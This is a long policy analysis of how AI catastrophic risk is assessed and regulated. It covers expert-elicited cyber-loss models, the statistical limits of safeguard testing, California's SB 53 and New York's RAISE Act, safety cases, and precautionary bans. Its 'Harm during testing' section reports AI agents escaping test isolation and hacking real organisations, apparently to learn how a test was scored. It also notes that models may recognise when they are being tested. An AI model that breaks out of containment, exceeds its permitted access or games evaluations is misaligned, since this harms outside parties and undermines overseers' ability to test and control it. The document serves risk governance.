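An attack succeeds only if the criminals complete every step. Nine of the steps can fail, and their estimated chances of success range from 50 to 90 per cent. Multiplying these gives the whole attack a 6.4 per cent chance of success. Ten groups making 200 attempts each a year would therefore carry out 128 successful attacks, costing roughly $102 million in total at about $0.8 million each.

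Each number depends on further estimates. To reach the figure of ten groups, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminal partners of ransomware suppliers, then estimate how many work in teams of the right size, choose companies of this size and use this type of attack. For the number of attempts, they had three rough figures of 150, 350 and 400, and chose 200. The figure of 350 assumes that about one attempt in ten succeeds. With the model's success rate of 6.4 per cent, the same reasoning would give about 550, which is above their high estimate. Readers can find such problems because every step is published, and this is the method's main virtue.

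#### Estimating the effect of AI

No statistics connect a score on a hacking test with the number of successful crimes, so the researchers asked 43 cybersecurity specialists for estimates, and nine agreed to take part. The experts saw tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench and from BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. For each task, they assumed that criminals had an AI able to solve it and estimated each factor in the attack. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. After discussing their reasons in an online workshop, they estimated everything again.

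This required each expert to make about 50 estimates per round for a single kind of attack. For the other eight kinds, the researchers instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different imaginary experts. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

A computer simulation then combined the estimates. It picked one expert, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The result is a spread of possible yearly losses, which shows how unsure the experts are.

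In the models, the best AI available in October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine kinds of attack, most of all in fraud by amateurs. AI that could solve every task in both tests would increase losses further. No single factor explained the increases across all nine.

The estimated losses fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues suggest two reasons. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates of losses without AI, which by itself lowered the average. This second reason is an artefact of the method and is not evidence about crime.

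The team could compare human and simulated experts only on ransomware against smaller companies. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Even the simulated experts' estimates alone spanned a factor of about 200, from about $9 million to $1.7 billion in yearly losses with the AI of October 2025.

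Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think comparisons between risks are more useful, for example when defenders choose which step of an attack to block first.

#### The missing tail

They also admit that the method handles extreme losses poorly. Experts estimate the average damage and their uncertainty about that average, and have to allow for rare disasters in their heads. But the damage per attack probably has a fat tail. The researchers suggest modelling the tail separately, and note that a decision-maker may care more about the chance that losses exceed some limit than about the expected loss.

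A small change to the ransomware example shows how much this could matter. If one successful attack in 10,000 disabled something that many other businesses depend on and cost $10 billion, the average cost of an attack would rise by $1 million, more than doubling. The expected yearly loss would rise from $102 million to about $230 million. With 128 successful attacks a year, such a disaster would happen only about once in 78 years, so the experts would probably never have seen one.

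The model also covers only financial losses, even when an attack on infrastructure could kill people. Murray and colleagues say that a completely new kind of attack would need a different approach.

### What risk modellers have not solved

Murray also helped to write the paper on the 2026 workshop, which sets out problems that would affect almost any model of this kind.

Factors in a risk model can rise and fall together. Modellers usually assume that they are independent, because five factors have 10 pairs that may be linked and ten factors have 45. If an attack has five steps that each succeed half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time when the steps are independent, but 50 per cent of the time when one underlying skill decides all five. An AI model that is good at one step is often good at the others. The cyber study partly accounts for this by asking experts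 how likely each step is to succeed once the previous one has, and by tying the estimates to the same tests of ability.

Nine kinds of attack are also only a fraction of what could go wrong, so the sum of their losses is at best a lower bound on the total. According to Jackson and colleagues, a lower bound can still help compare safeguards. It is much less useful for deciding that a model is safe enough to release, which requires an upper bound.

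Modellers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes, which the models are partly meant to help prevent. They can still check whether small changes in the inputs cause large changes in the result, but a model can pass this test and be wrong. The models' starting point, the harm criminals would do without AI, is also becoming harder to estimate as criminals use AI for routine work.

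The workshop paper recommends building several models with different assumptions. If their estimates of the total loss differ but the same safeguard ranks first in each, a decision-maker can have some confidence in the ranking. As with the collider's safety arguments, this helps less if the models share a mistake, for example because they all use estimates from the same few experts or the same AI system.

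### Scenarios and underwriters

Any such calculation leaves out disasters that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central difficulty in assessing advanced AI. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. A record of past losses covers only the first group.

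One proposal uses two separate teams. One writes detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes, including their causes and the measures that might stop them. The other, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely each scenario is and what it would cost. This separation should prevent the people who write a scenario from also judging its probability. The teams repeat the process regularly, and decision-makers receive a summary.

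The calculation starts from a standard insurance model. If a type of disaster happens on average λ times a year and costs m on average, the expected yearly loss is λ × m. If a disaster has never happened, an estimate from the record alone is zero. If the writers describe that disaster and the underwriters estimate that it would happen once every 500 years and cost $50 billion, the expected loss becomes $100 million a year. The procedure can also reduce fear, because a frightening story may look much less likely once someone has to explain every event it depends on.

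The proposal has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, wind direction and time of day. The question that Carpenter and colleagues reproduce covers only losses. It shows that underwriters can estimate the cost of an event that has never happened, but not that they can estimate its probability.

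In this respect the exercise resembles the American worst-case rule of 1978. The new proposal adds people whose regular job is to imagine such events, so an agency would not need a lawsuit to make it consider one. There would still be no way to know how many events these people had missed.

### The limits in numbers

A developer that tests a safeguard 10,000 times without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures, because (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 failures. To rule out rates above one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

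This calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which is a poor assumption for attackers, who look for weak points and can try again. Even an attacker who chose attempts at random would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 10,000 tries against a safeguard with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000.

Experiments with people can show more directly whether a model helps someone do harm, but they are expensive, so they are small. In 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over the summer of 2025, the participants tried harmless biology tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5 per cent) and five in the other group (7 per cent) completed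 the core set of tasks.

When the researchers combined the results of the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI reducing success by about a quarter, more than doubling it, or anything in between. The trial found no statistically significant benefit, but a regulator could not conclude from this that the benefit was small. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with more capable ones.

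The risk of catastrophe as a whole is even more uncertain. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3 per cent among the specialists and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters.

The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to discuss their reasons at length. By the end, the worried group's median probability of extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The first figure is about 170 times the second, and neither group had changed its estimate much. An assessor who multiplied each probability by the same loss would get two expected losses that justify completely different policies. Averaging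 them would not help, because no record shows which group is closer to the truth.

### Harm during testing

An impact assessment should come before the decision to go ahead. For AI models, that is usually the decision to release the model, but in 2026 several models caused harm before release.

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI found that its own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, earlier that month. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from outside systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

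Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests going back to April. The company had set up the test environments wrongly. In September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

In these cases, the assessment itself was the dangerous activity. Testing whether a model can break into computers requires running a model that may be able to do so, and testers get the result only after the agents have started. An accurate result does not undo any harm the test caused, just as an accurate report on the road would not have repaired the wetland if the county had damaged it during the survey.

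The EU rules address part of this problem. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and under the code, developers should run lighter tests at chosen points during training and continue only if the risks are acceptable. But the full assessment is due around the time of release. A developer would need to assess each dangerous test beforehand, assuming that the model may be more capable than expected, and have someone check the barriers around the test. This is much easier than assessing the model's effects on the world, because a test has a place, a time and known connections to the outside.

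### The case for imperfect assessment

Defenders of risk assessment can accept nearly all of these limits, because they don't claim that it gives a reliable probability of catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues argue that building a risk model is useful even before anyone puts numbers into it, because modellers who write down how a capability would lead to harm find missing evidence and steps where a safeguard could block many attacks at once. The Reactor Safety Study was also more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the overall risk.

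Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may not notice that one expects ten criminal groups and the other forty. Once they notice, they can look for evidence about the number of groups.

Testing also finds faults that developers can repair, which is useful even when testers don't know how many other faults exist. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that US government specialists had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

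This is good evidence that assessments find hazards, and abandoning them because their totals are unreliable would be a mistake. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, since the company could correct the flaws in ChatGPT Agent after release. When a first failure might be irreversible, the number of hazards that testers missed matters more than the number they found, and a list of repaired faults gives little indication of how many they missed.

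## Fixed duties for developers, 2023 to 2026

A prescriptive rule adds to an assessment by requiring a safeguard whatever the tests show, so that the safeguard can protect people from a hazard the testers missed. Under the EU code, a developer that finds its risks acceptable may release its model. By contrast, a law requiring every developer to encrypt its model's weights would apply even to a developer that thought theft unlikely. An inspector could check the encryption without judging whether the developer's risk assessment was sound.

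The drawback of a fixed duty is that it also applies to models that don't need it. Suppose developers release 100 models, five of which are dangerous without a certain safeguard, and tests identify four of the five. The safeguard works and costs $20 million per model. If developers must add it only to the models that tests identify as dangerous, they spend $80 million and release one dangerous model without it. If they must add it to every model, they spend $2 billion and release no dangerous model without it. The extra $1.92 billion is worth spending only if the expected harm from the missed model is greater than that. Applying the rule only to the 20 largest models would cut the extra cost to $320 million, and would still cover all five dangerous models if they were among those 20.

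Fixed duties make the most sense where the harm is severe, the safeguard is cheap and the tests are unreliable. They also need a simple way to exempt most models.

### When a specific rule is justified

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a speed limit, with general principles, such as an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. To write a rule, the lawmaker has to know beforehand which conduct is safe, whereas a principle leaves the company to work this out and a regulator to judge the result. Most real requirements fall between the two.

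Four conditions favour a specific rule: experts understand the risk, they know which conduct reduces it, companies need legal certainty, and the companies' interests differ from the public's.

Securing a model's weights meets these conditions fairly well. A thief who copies the weights can bypass the model's protections and use it for a fraction of what it cost to train. National security specialists know a good deal about keeping out even foreign governments, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have drafted fairly detailed guidance for AI. Legal certainty is valuable because secure data centres take a long time to plan and build. The developer's interests only partly match the public's, because the company would lose its investment in a theft but other people might suffer most of the harm.

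Schuett and colleagues place this duty in the middle of the range because it is less clear how well defences work against attacks unique to AI. A regulator could probably set fixed rules now for ordinary measures, such as limiting who can copy the weights and logging every copy, and cover the rest with a principle.

Monitoring for misuse meets the conditions less well. A developer can filter users' requests and the model's answers, review usage records and restrict access, but the best techniques keep changing. For several years, developers taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly by training them on human ratings of their answers. By 2024, some research suggested that intervening in a model's internal workings might be more effective. A law passed before then that required training on ratings could have tied developers to a weaker method.

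Schuett and colleagues would rather have standards bodies set a goal, such as how well a model's safeguards must withstand prompts meant to bypass them. This kind of performance standard depends on tests, which can't rule out rare failures or cover every attack. Monitoring, however, may need a more specific rule. It costs money and may annoy customers, so a developer that interprets a vague principle for itself may do too little.

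A company with a conflict of interest can also follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, so the conflict alone does not settle the choice between rules and principles. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules as good practice becomes clearer. They would already set specific rules for what developers must report. Their advice depends on regulators being better at judging a company's safety practices than at prescribing them. That seems right for now, but they acknowledge that regulators still have limited expertise.

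### Computing power as a trigger

Lawmakers have mostly decided which developers have special duties by the amount of computation used to train their models. The AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, used 10²⁶ for its reporting duties.

The number of operations used in training is a crude measure of dangerous ability, which is what lawmakers care about. But abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, and a duty such as securing the weights has to apply before then. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and an outsider can roughly check the estimate from the number of chips and how long they ran. Schuett and colleagues point out that computing power only approximates ability, which only approximates risk. They see the threshold as a first filter, after which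 the developer has to assess the model properly. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can apply the duties to a model below the threshold.

Developers weaken the filter when they learn to get more ability from the same computing power. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with leading American ones. The usual estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

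6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This estimate is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of 10²⁶. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time, a figure Prabhakar and colleagues cite. For the estimate to be right, each chip would have had to do about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is well within its limits.

If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2027 and less than 10²⁵ by 2030. The threshold would still cover the first developers to reach the ability, since they would probably need the most computing power. It would miss the many developers that could reach the ability a few years later. Lawmakers could lower the threshold to cover them, but that would also bring in harmless models.

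### California and New York

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened a group of experts to propose a different approach, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He signed the bill that followed, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law.

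| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The same |
| Catastrophe | One incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in property damage | Largely follows California |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
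| Compulsory outside audits | None | None |
| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

In California, the full set of duties applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

California limits its definition of catastrophe by cause as well as by scale. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, covers only "foreseeable and material" risks of three kinds: a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition would probably exclude a shared fault that made hospital software recommend the wrong dose and killed 60 patients.

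#### Duties that are truly fixed

Both laws centre on a safety plan that large developers must write and publish. In California, a developer must also follow its plan, which has to cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. But it only has to describe its approach to each. A developer that promises monthly outside tests breaks the law if it skips one, but a developer that promises only to consider outside tests where appropriate can hardly break it. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague. They can also weaken their plans later, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

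Other duties do not depend on what the developer writes in its plan:

- In California, a developer must publish basic facts about a new model, including its intended uses, by the time of release. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments.
- In both states, it must report serious incidents by the deadline.
- In California, it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or punish safety staff who report a serious danger.
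- In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* adds that the developer must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a required share.

These fixed duties all concern information. Neither law requires every covered model to have a particular safeguard. This is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended, since they thought lawmakers could already specify some practices, including reporting.

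Even a fixed reporting duty depends on what counts as an incident. In California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so it would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Gomez and others found similar gaps in a comparison cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). California does not require reports of near misses, has no way to add up related small incidents, and does not treat a case as more urgent because the harm would be irreversible. This is a serious weakness for rare catastrophes, because near misses may be the only evidence before the first disaster.

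The fines are also small. California's full duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. For a company of that size, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation is 0.6 per cent. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

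Binding duties on developers are also rare elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, that have no leading developer of their own. They found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Apart from the EU, none of the 20 requires a developer to evaluate its model.

### What experts would require

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts which of 27 measures would work against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, help with weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. The researchers drew the measures from a literature review and refined them at a workshop. Each range in the table runs from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most. The last column compares the researchers' eight priority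 measures with California's law.

| Measure | Experts who thought it effective | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Fixed duty to report, for serious incidents |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Developer's own plan |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% | Developer's own plan |
| Outside review of the developer's testing | 63–83% | Developer's own plan |
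| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | Fixed duty |
| Boards, officers and auditors responsible for risk | 59–79% | Developer's own plan |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | Developer's own plan |
| Limits set by a third party that halt work | 51–78% | Developer sets its own thresholds |

The survey and the law differ most clearly on independent audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety plans. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this duty would start only in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law left out the audit requirement.

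The survey is better evidence that experts want these measures than that lawmakers can already write them as rules. At least 91 per cent of the experts considered each measure technically feasible, but they were told to assume that the hard parts were done: the law required the measure, companies carried it out well and competent regulators supervised it. An "independent audit" is a good idea, for example, but the term doesn't specify what the auditor may see or what counts as a pass.

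The sample was also uneven, with about 41 per cent of the experts working in universities, 40 per cent in non-profit organisations and only 8 per cent, or six people, in industry. Even a random sample of 76 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the order of the top few measures means little. The strong agreement on incident reporting is still useful evidence, because it fits Schuett and colleagues' separate argument that such reporting is ready for specific rules.

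### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It falls between a rule and an assessment because the developer has a fixed duty to make the argument but chooses how to make it. Unlike an environmental impact statement, a safety case must conclude that the system is safe enough, and a regulator may have the power to reject it.

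Suppose a developer claims that its model won't enable amateurs to make a dangerous virus. It could argue that the model gives too little help, citing a trial on inexperienced people. It could argue separately that its safeguards block requests for such help, citing 10,000 failed attempts to get past them. A reviewer can then challenge each step. For instance, the trial may have been too small, and 10,000 attempts cannot rule out rarer safeguard failures.

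Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the early 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But safety cases can fail. Contractors had recently completed one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod fleet when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed serious dangers. A team that must prove a system safe has little reason to look for evidence that it is unsafe, so the reviewer needs people whose job is to look for flaws.

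Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers could submit a safety case before they deploy a new system. But the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, so a regulator might want a safety case earlier, before training continues past a set point. At that stage the developer can test only an unfinished model whose abilities are still changing, so the developer could reasonably argue little more than that the next stage of training is safe and that the barriers around the model will hold.

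### Three objections to fixed duties

Critics object that specific rules soon go out of date. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules, but these failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and many considered them too burdensome. From the 1990s the regulators moved towards principles. Unlike AI regulators, they had started out with more expertise than the industry.

Lawmakers can reduce the risk that fixed duties become outdated by putting the lasting duty in a statute and letting a regulator change the details. In California, a state department must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update the law's main definitions, including the 10²⁶ threshold, but only the legislature can change them. An outdated rule also does less harm if it sets a minimum. For example, a requirement to log every copy of a model's weights will probably still be useful in ten years,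 even if it is no longer enough.

Another objection is that companies will comply only on paper. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution during the test. AI models may also recognise when they are being tested. Regulators can respond with varied tests, unannounced inspections and protection for employees who report cheating. Vaguer duties would not avoid the problem, and they would give inspectors less definite things to check. Oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico, for example, submitted spill plans that mentioned walruses, which do not live there.

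Fixed duties may also favour large firms. A security programme that costs $20 million a year takes 4 per cent of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales, but 0.1 per cent at one with $20 billion. The usual answer is to exempt smaller developers, and California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that their models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. The revenue test already exempts some companies at the frontier from writing a safety plan, since a new company that has raised billions from investors but sold little can train a model as powerful as any. Such a company would still have to report serious incidents, but it could not be fined under the law for failing to do so, because the fines apply only to large developers.

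## Prohibitions and how they combine with assessment, 2021 to 2026

Unlike a fixed duty, which changes how a developer does something, a prohibition stops the developer from doing it. Lawmakers who ban an activity don't need to know which safeguard would make it safe or trust anyone's assessment of it. But they give up the activity's benefits, and when the risk is a rare catastrophe, they usually have to justify that loss without a defensible estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

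The best-known justification is the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a mild form of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the strong form, nobody may start a suspect activity until they have shown it is safe.

### The argument from ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends the strong form of the principle only for harm that could spread through a whole society or ecosystem and that nobody could undo. The paper calls such harm ruin, a term from the mathematics of gambling and insurance. A gambler is ruined when he has lost all his money and so cannot bet again to win it back.

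Taleb and colleagues first argue that repetition makes small risks of ruin unacceptable. If an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin each time, doing it once looks reasonable, and so does doing it again. But the chance of ruin reaches about 10 per cent after 1,000 attempts and 63 per cent after 10,000. They also measure harm by adding up the destruction for as long as it lasts. Ruin lasts for ever, so they count the harm as infinite, and even a tiny chance of infinite harm outweighs every finite benefit. They include the infinity in their definition of the harm, whereas Weitzman derived the infinity in his dismal theorem from assumptions about uncertainty.

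Taleb and colleagues decide which activities qualify by asking whether the harm could spread. They think scientists can often answer this by studying the connections within a system, without predicting a particular disaster. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, figures going back to the 1980s looked stable, but firms had become so dependent on one another that a local shock could spread around the world. Taleb and colleagues concluded that nuclear energy poses a comparatively limited and well-understood risk, while genetically modified crops need severe limits.

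The arithmetic of repetition is correct if the risk stays the same. But if people learn from each attempt and halve an initial risk of 1 in 10,000 every time, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 2 in 10,000. Treating ruin as infinite harm is a bigger problem, because it makes a 1 in 10 chance of ruin and a 1 in a billion chance equally unacceptable and gives no guidance when every option carries some chance. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, such as the natural variations that the Earth has survived for billions of years. Somebody still has to judge which of the remaining risks are genuine, and that can't be settled mathematically. A reply published by The NESS (2014), a sceptics' society in New England, described the argument about modified crops as mathematically rigorous but "too absolute" and biologically naive.

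### Acting without a probability

Cass Sunstein rejects the precautionary principle as a general guide, but in 2005 he suggested turning it into an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potential catastrophes that nobody can assign a probability to. Arbel, Tokson and Lin apply this idea to AI in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They recommend a maximin strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad.

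Suppose a government can allow a technology or restrict it, with these results:

| | Technology is safe | Technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Gain of 100 | Loss of 10,000 |
| Restrict | Gain of 30 | Loss of 50 |

Under maximin, the government compares only the two losses and chooses restriction, so it needs no probability. The usual complaint about maximin is that the government would make the same choice even if allowing a safe technology brought a gain of a million. A government can partly meet this complaint by calculating how likely the danger would have to be for restriction to have the better average result, which in this example is about 0.7 per cent. If nobody can show that the danger is less likely than that, restriction is a reasonable choice on ordinary grounds too.

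Arbel and colleagues give four answers to the objection that caution would deprive society of AI's benefits. First, many of those benefits come with harms, such as growth that puts people out of work, and regulation need not stop all use of AI. Second, avoiding extinction can justify giving up very large gains, because human life is already valuable and people will go on inventing things without extremely capable AI. Third, a government could relax its rules in an emergency, for instance if AI were needed to deflect an asteroid. Fourth, later generations can still decide to speed up AI development, but they cannot reverse an extinction. The fourth answer is the strongest because it depends only on the difference between a delay and a permanent loss. The third is weaker, since a government that had held back the technology for years might not have it in time.

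They would allow AI research but require official approval before a company develops or deploys a system. They would also consider prohibiting a few practices, including systems that repeatedly improve themselves and highly autonomous ones. Companies have since made autonomous agents an ordinary product. As Collingridge would have predicted, a ban on them would now take away something many businesses use, whereas in 2024 it would have stopped only a planned product.

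In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this way of justifying restrictions. They argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophes have neither. In their view, a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

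Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, had already answered an earlier version of this argument. He wrote that the principle about freedom would invalidate many existing laws, and that governments act on climate change and pandemics without exact figures. He also thinks people can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of three steps: developers build an AI far more capable than humans, it pursues aims that conflict with human interests, and humans die out as other species have. Each step has partial precedents on which to base an estimate, from chess programs to invasive animals.

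This produces a very wide estimate. If reasonable people put the probability of each of the three steps anywhere between 10 and 60 per cent, the product ranges from 0.1 to 22 per cent. That is roughly the gap between the sceptical and worried forecasters convened by the Forecasting Research Institute. Such a range is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but lawmakers can't use it alone to choose between a ban and something milder, because they also need to know what the ban would cost and whether it would work.

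### What a restriction can cost

The economist James Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, objects that precaution gives no guidance because restrictions have victims too. His example is golden rice, which was engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by up to ten years, and he believes the delay led to countless deaths in poor countries. A government that had to avoid every option with a possible grave harm could neither approve the rice nor refuse it. This is a serious problem for the strong principle as a general rule, but less so for Taleb and colleagues, who apply the principle only to risks of ruin, although they did apply it to genetically modified crops.

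Broughel also warns against the kind of reasoning illustrated by "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fortune the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can always promise more. If the wallet holds $100 and Pascal sees a one in a trillion chance that the man will pay a thousand trillion dollars, the expected return is $1,000, so by expected value he should hand over the wallet. By the same reasoning, someone who describes a large enough catastrophe could justify any restriction. Broughel would require evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed rule would solve it.

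That remedy works against invented dangers, but it fails if the first clear evidence of a danger is the catastrophe itself. A better test would require a plausible mechanism, with evidence for each step that people can examine safely. Broughel himself accepts strict controls where a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

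Bans can also prevent people from learning. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, describes a British law of 1865 that required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of every self-powered vehicle. The article claims that after Parliament repealed the law in 1896, more people were hurt because they had never learned how fast such vehicles could go. It gives no casualty figures, but the mechanism is believable.

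Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting who can build or obtain powerful AI would make society less resilient, meaning less able to absorb harm and recover from it. With fewer models, more products would depend on each one, and an attacker who found a flaw in a model could exploit it in all the products that used it. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would be able to study the models closely. Governments might also neglect other defences, such as controls on biological materials, and be unprepared when somebody stole a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

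The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that nuclear controls can work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. The paper also cites the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, during which it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government eventually gave way, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

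These arguments are strong for cyber attacks, which companies can usually survive and learn from. They are weaker for an engineered pandemic, because a society can't recover from every loss. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, and they think testing models before release could give defenders useful time. If a restriction gives defenders only six months, its value depends on how people use that time. A government could, for example, require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and that protection would remain after the restriction had stopped working.

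### Banned uses

A ban also needs someone who can tell when a person has broken it. This is easiest when the ban covers a use.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. These include scoring people's social behaviour and then treating them unjustifiably badly, building a face-recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and reading employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Authorities can fine an offender up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. From 2 December 2026, the amended Act also bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who have not consented.

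Staff can often see that their employer has installed emotion-reading software, and an inspector can look at the contract. No one has to predict how much distress the software will cause. Some of the other bans are harder to enforce. Article 5 forbids manipulative techniques only if they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so an inspector would have to assess the effects. Under the new ban on intimate images, a victim can show the picture to the police, but by then the harm has happened. A general-purpose image model can produce such pictures unless its developer blocks the requests, and only tests can show how well the blocks work.

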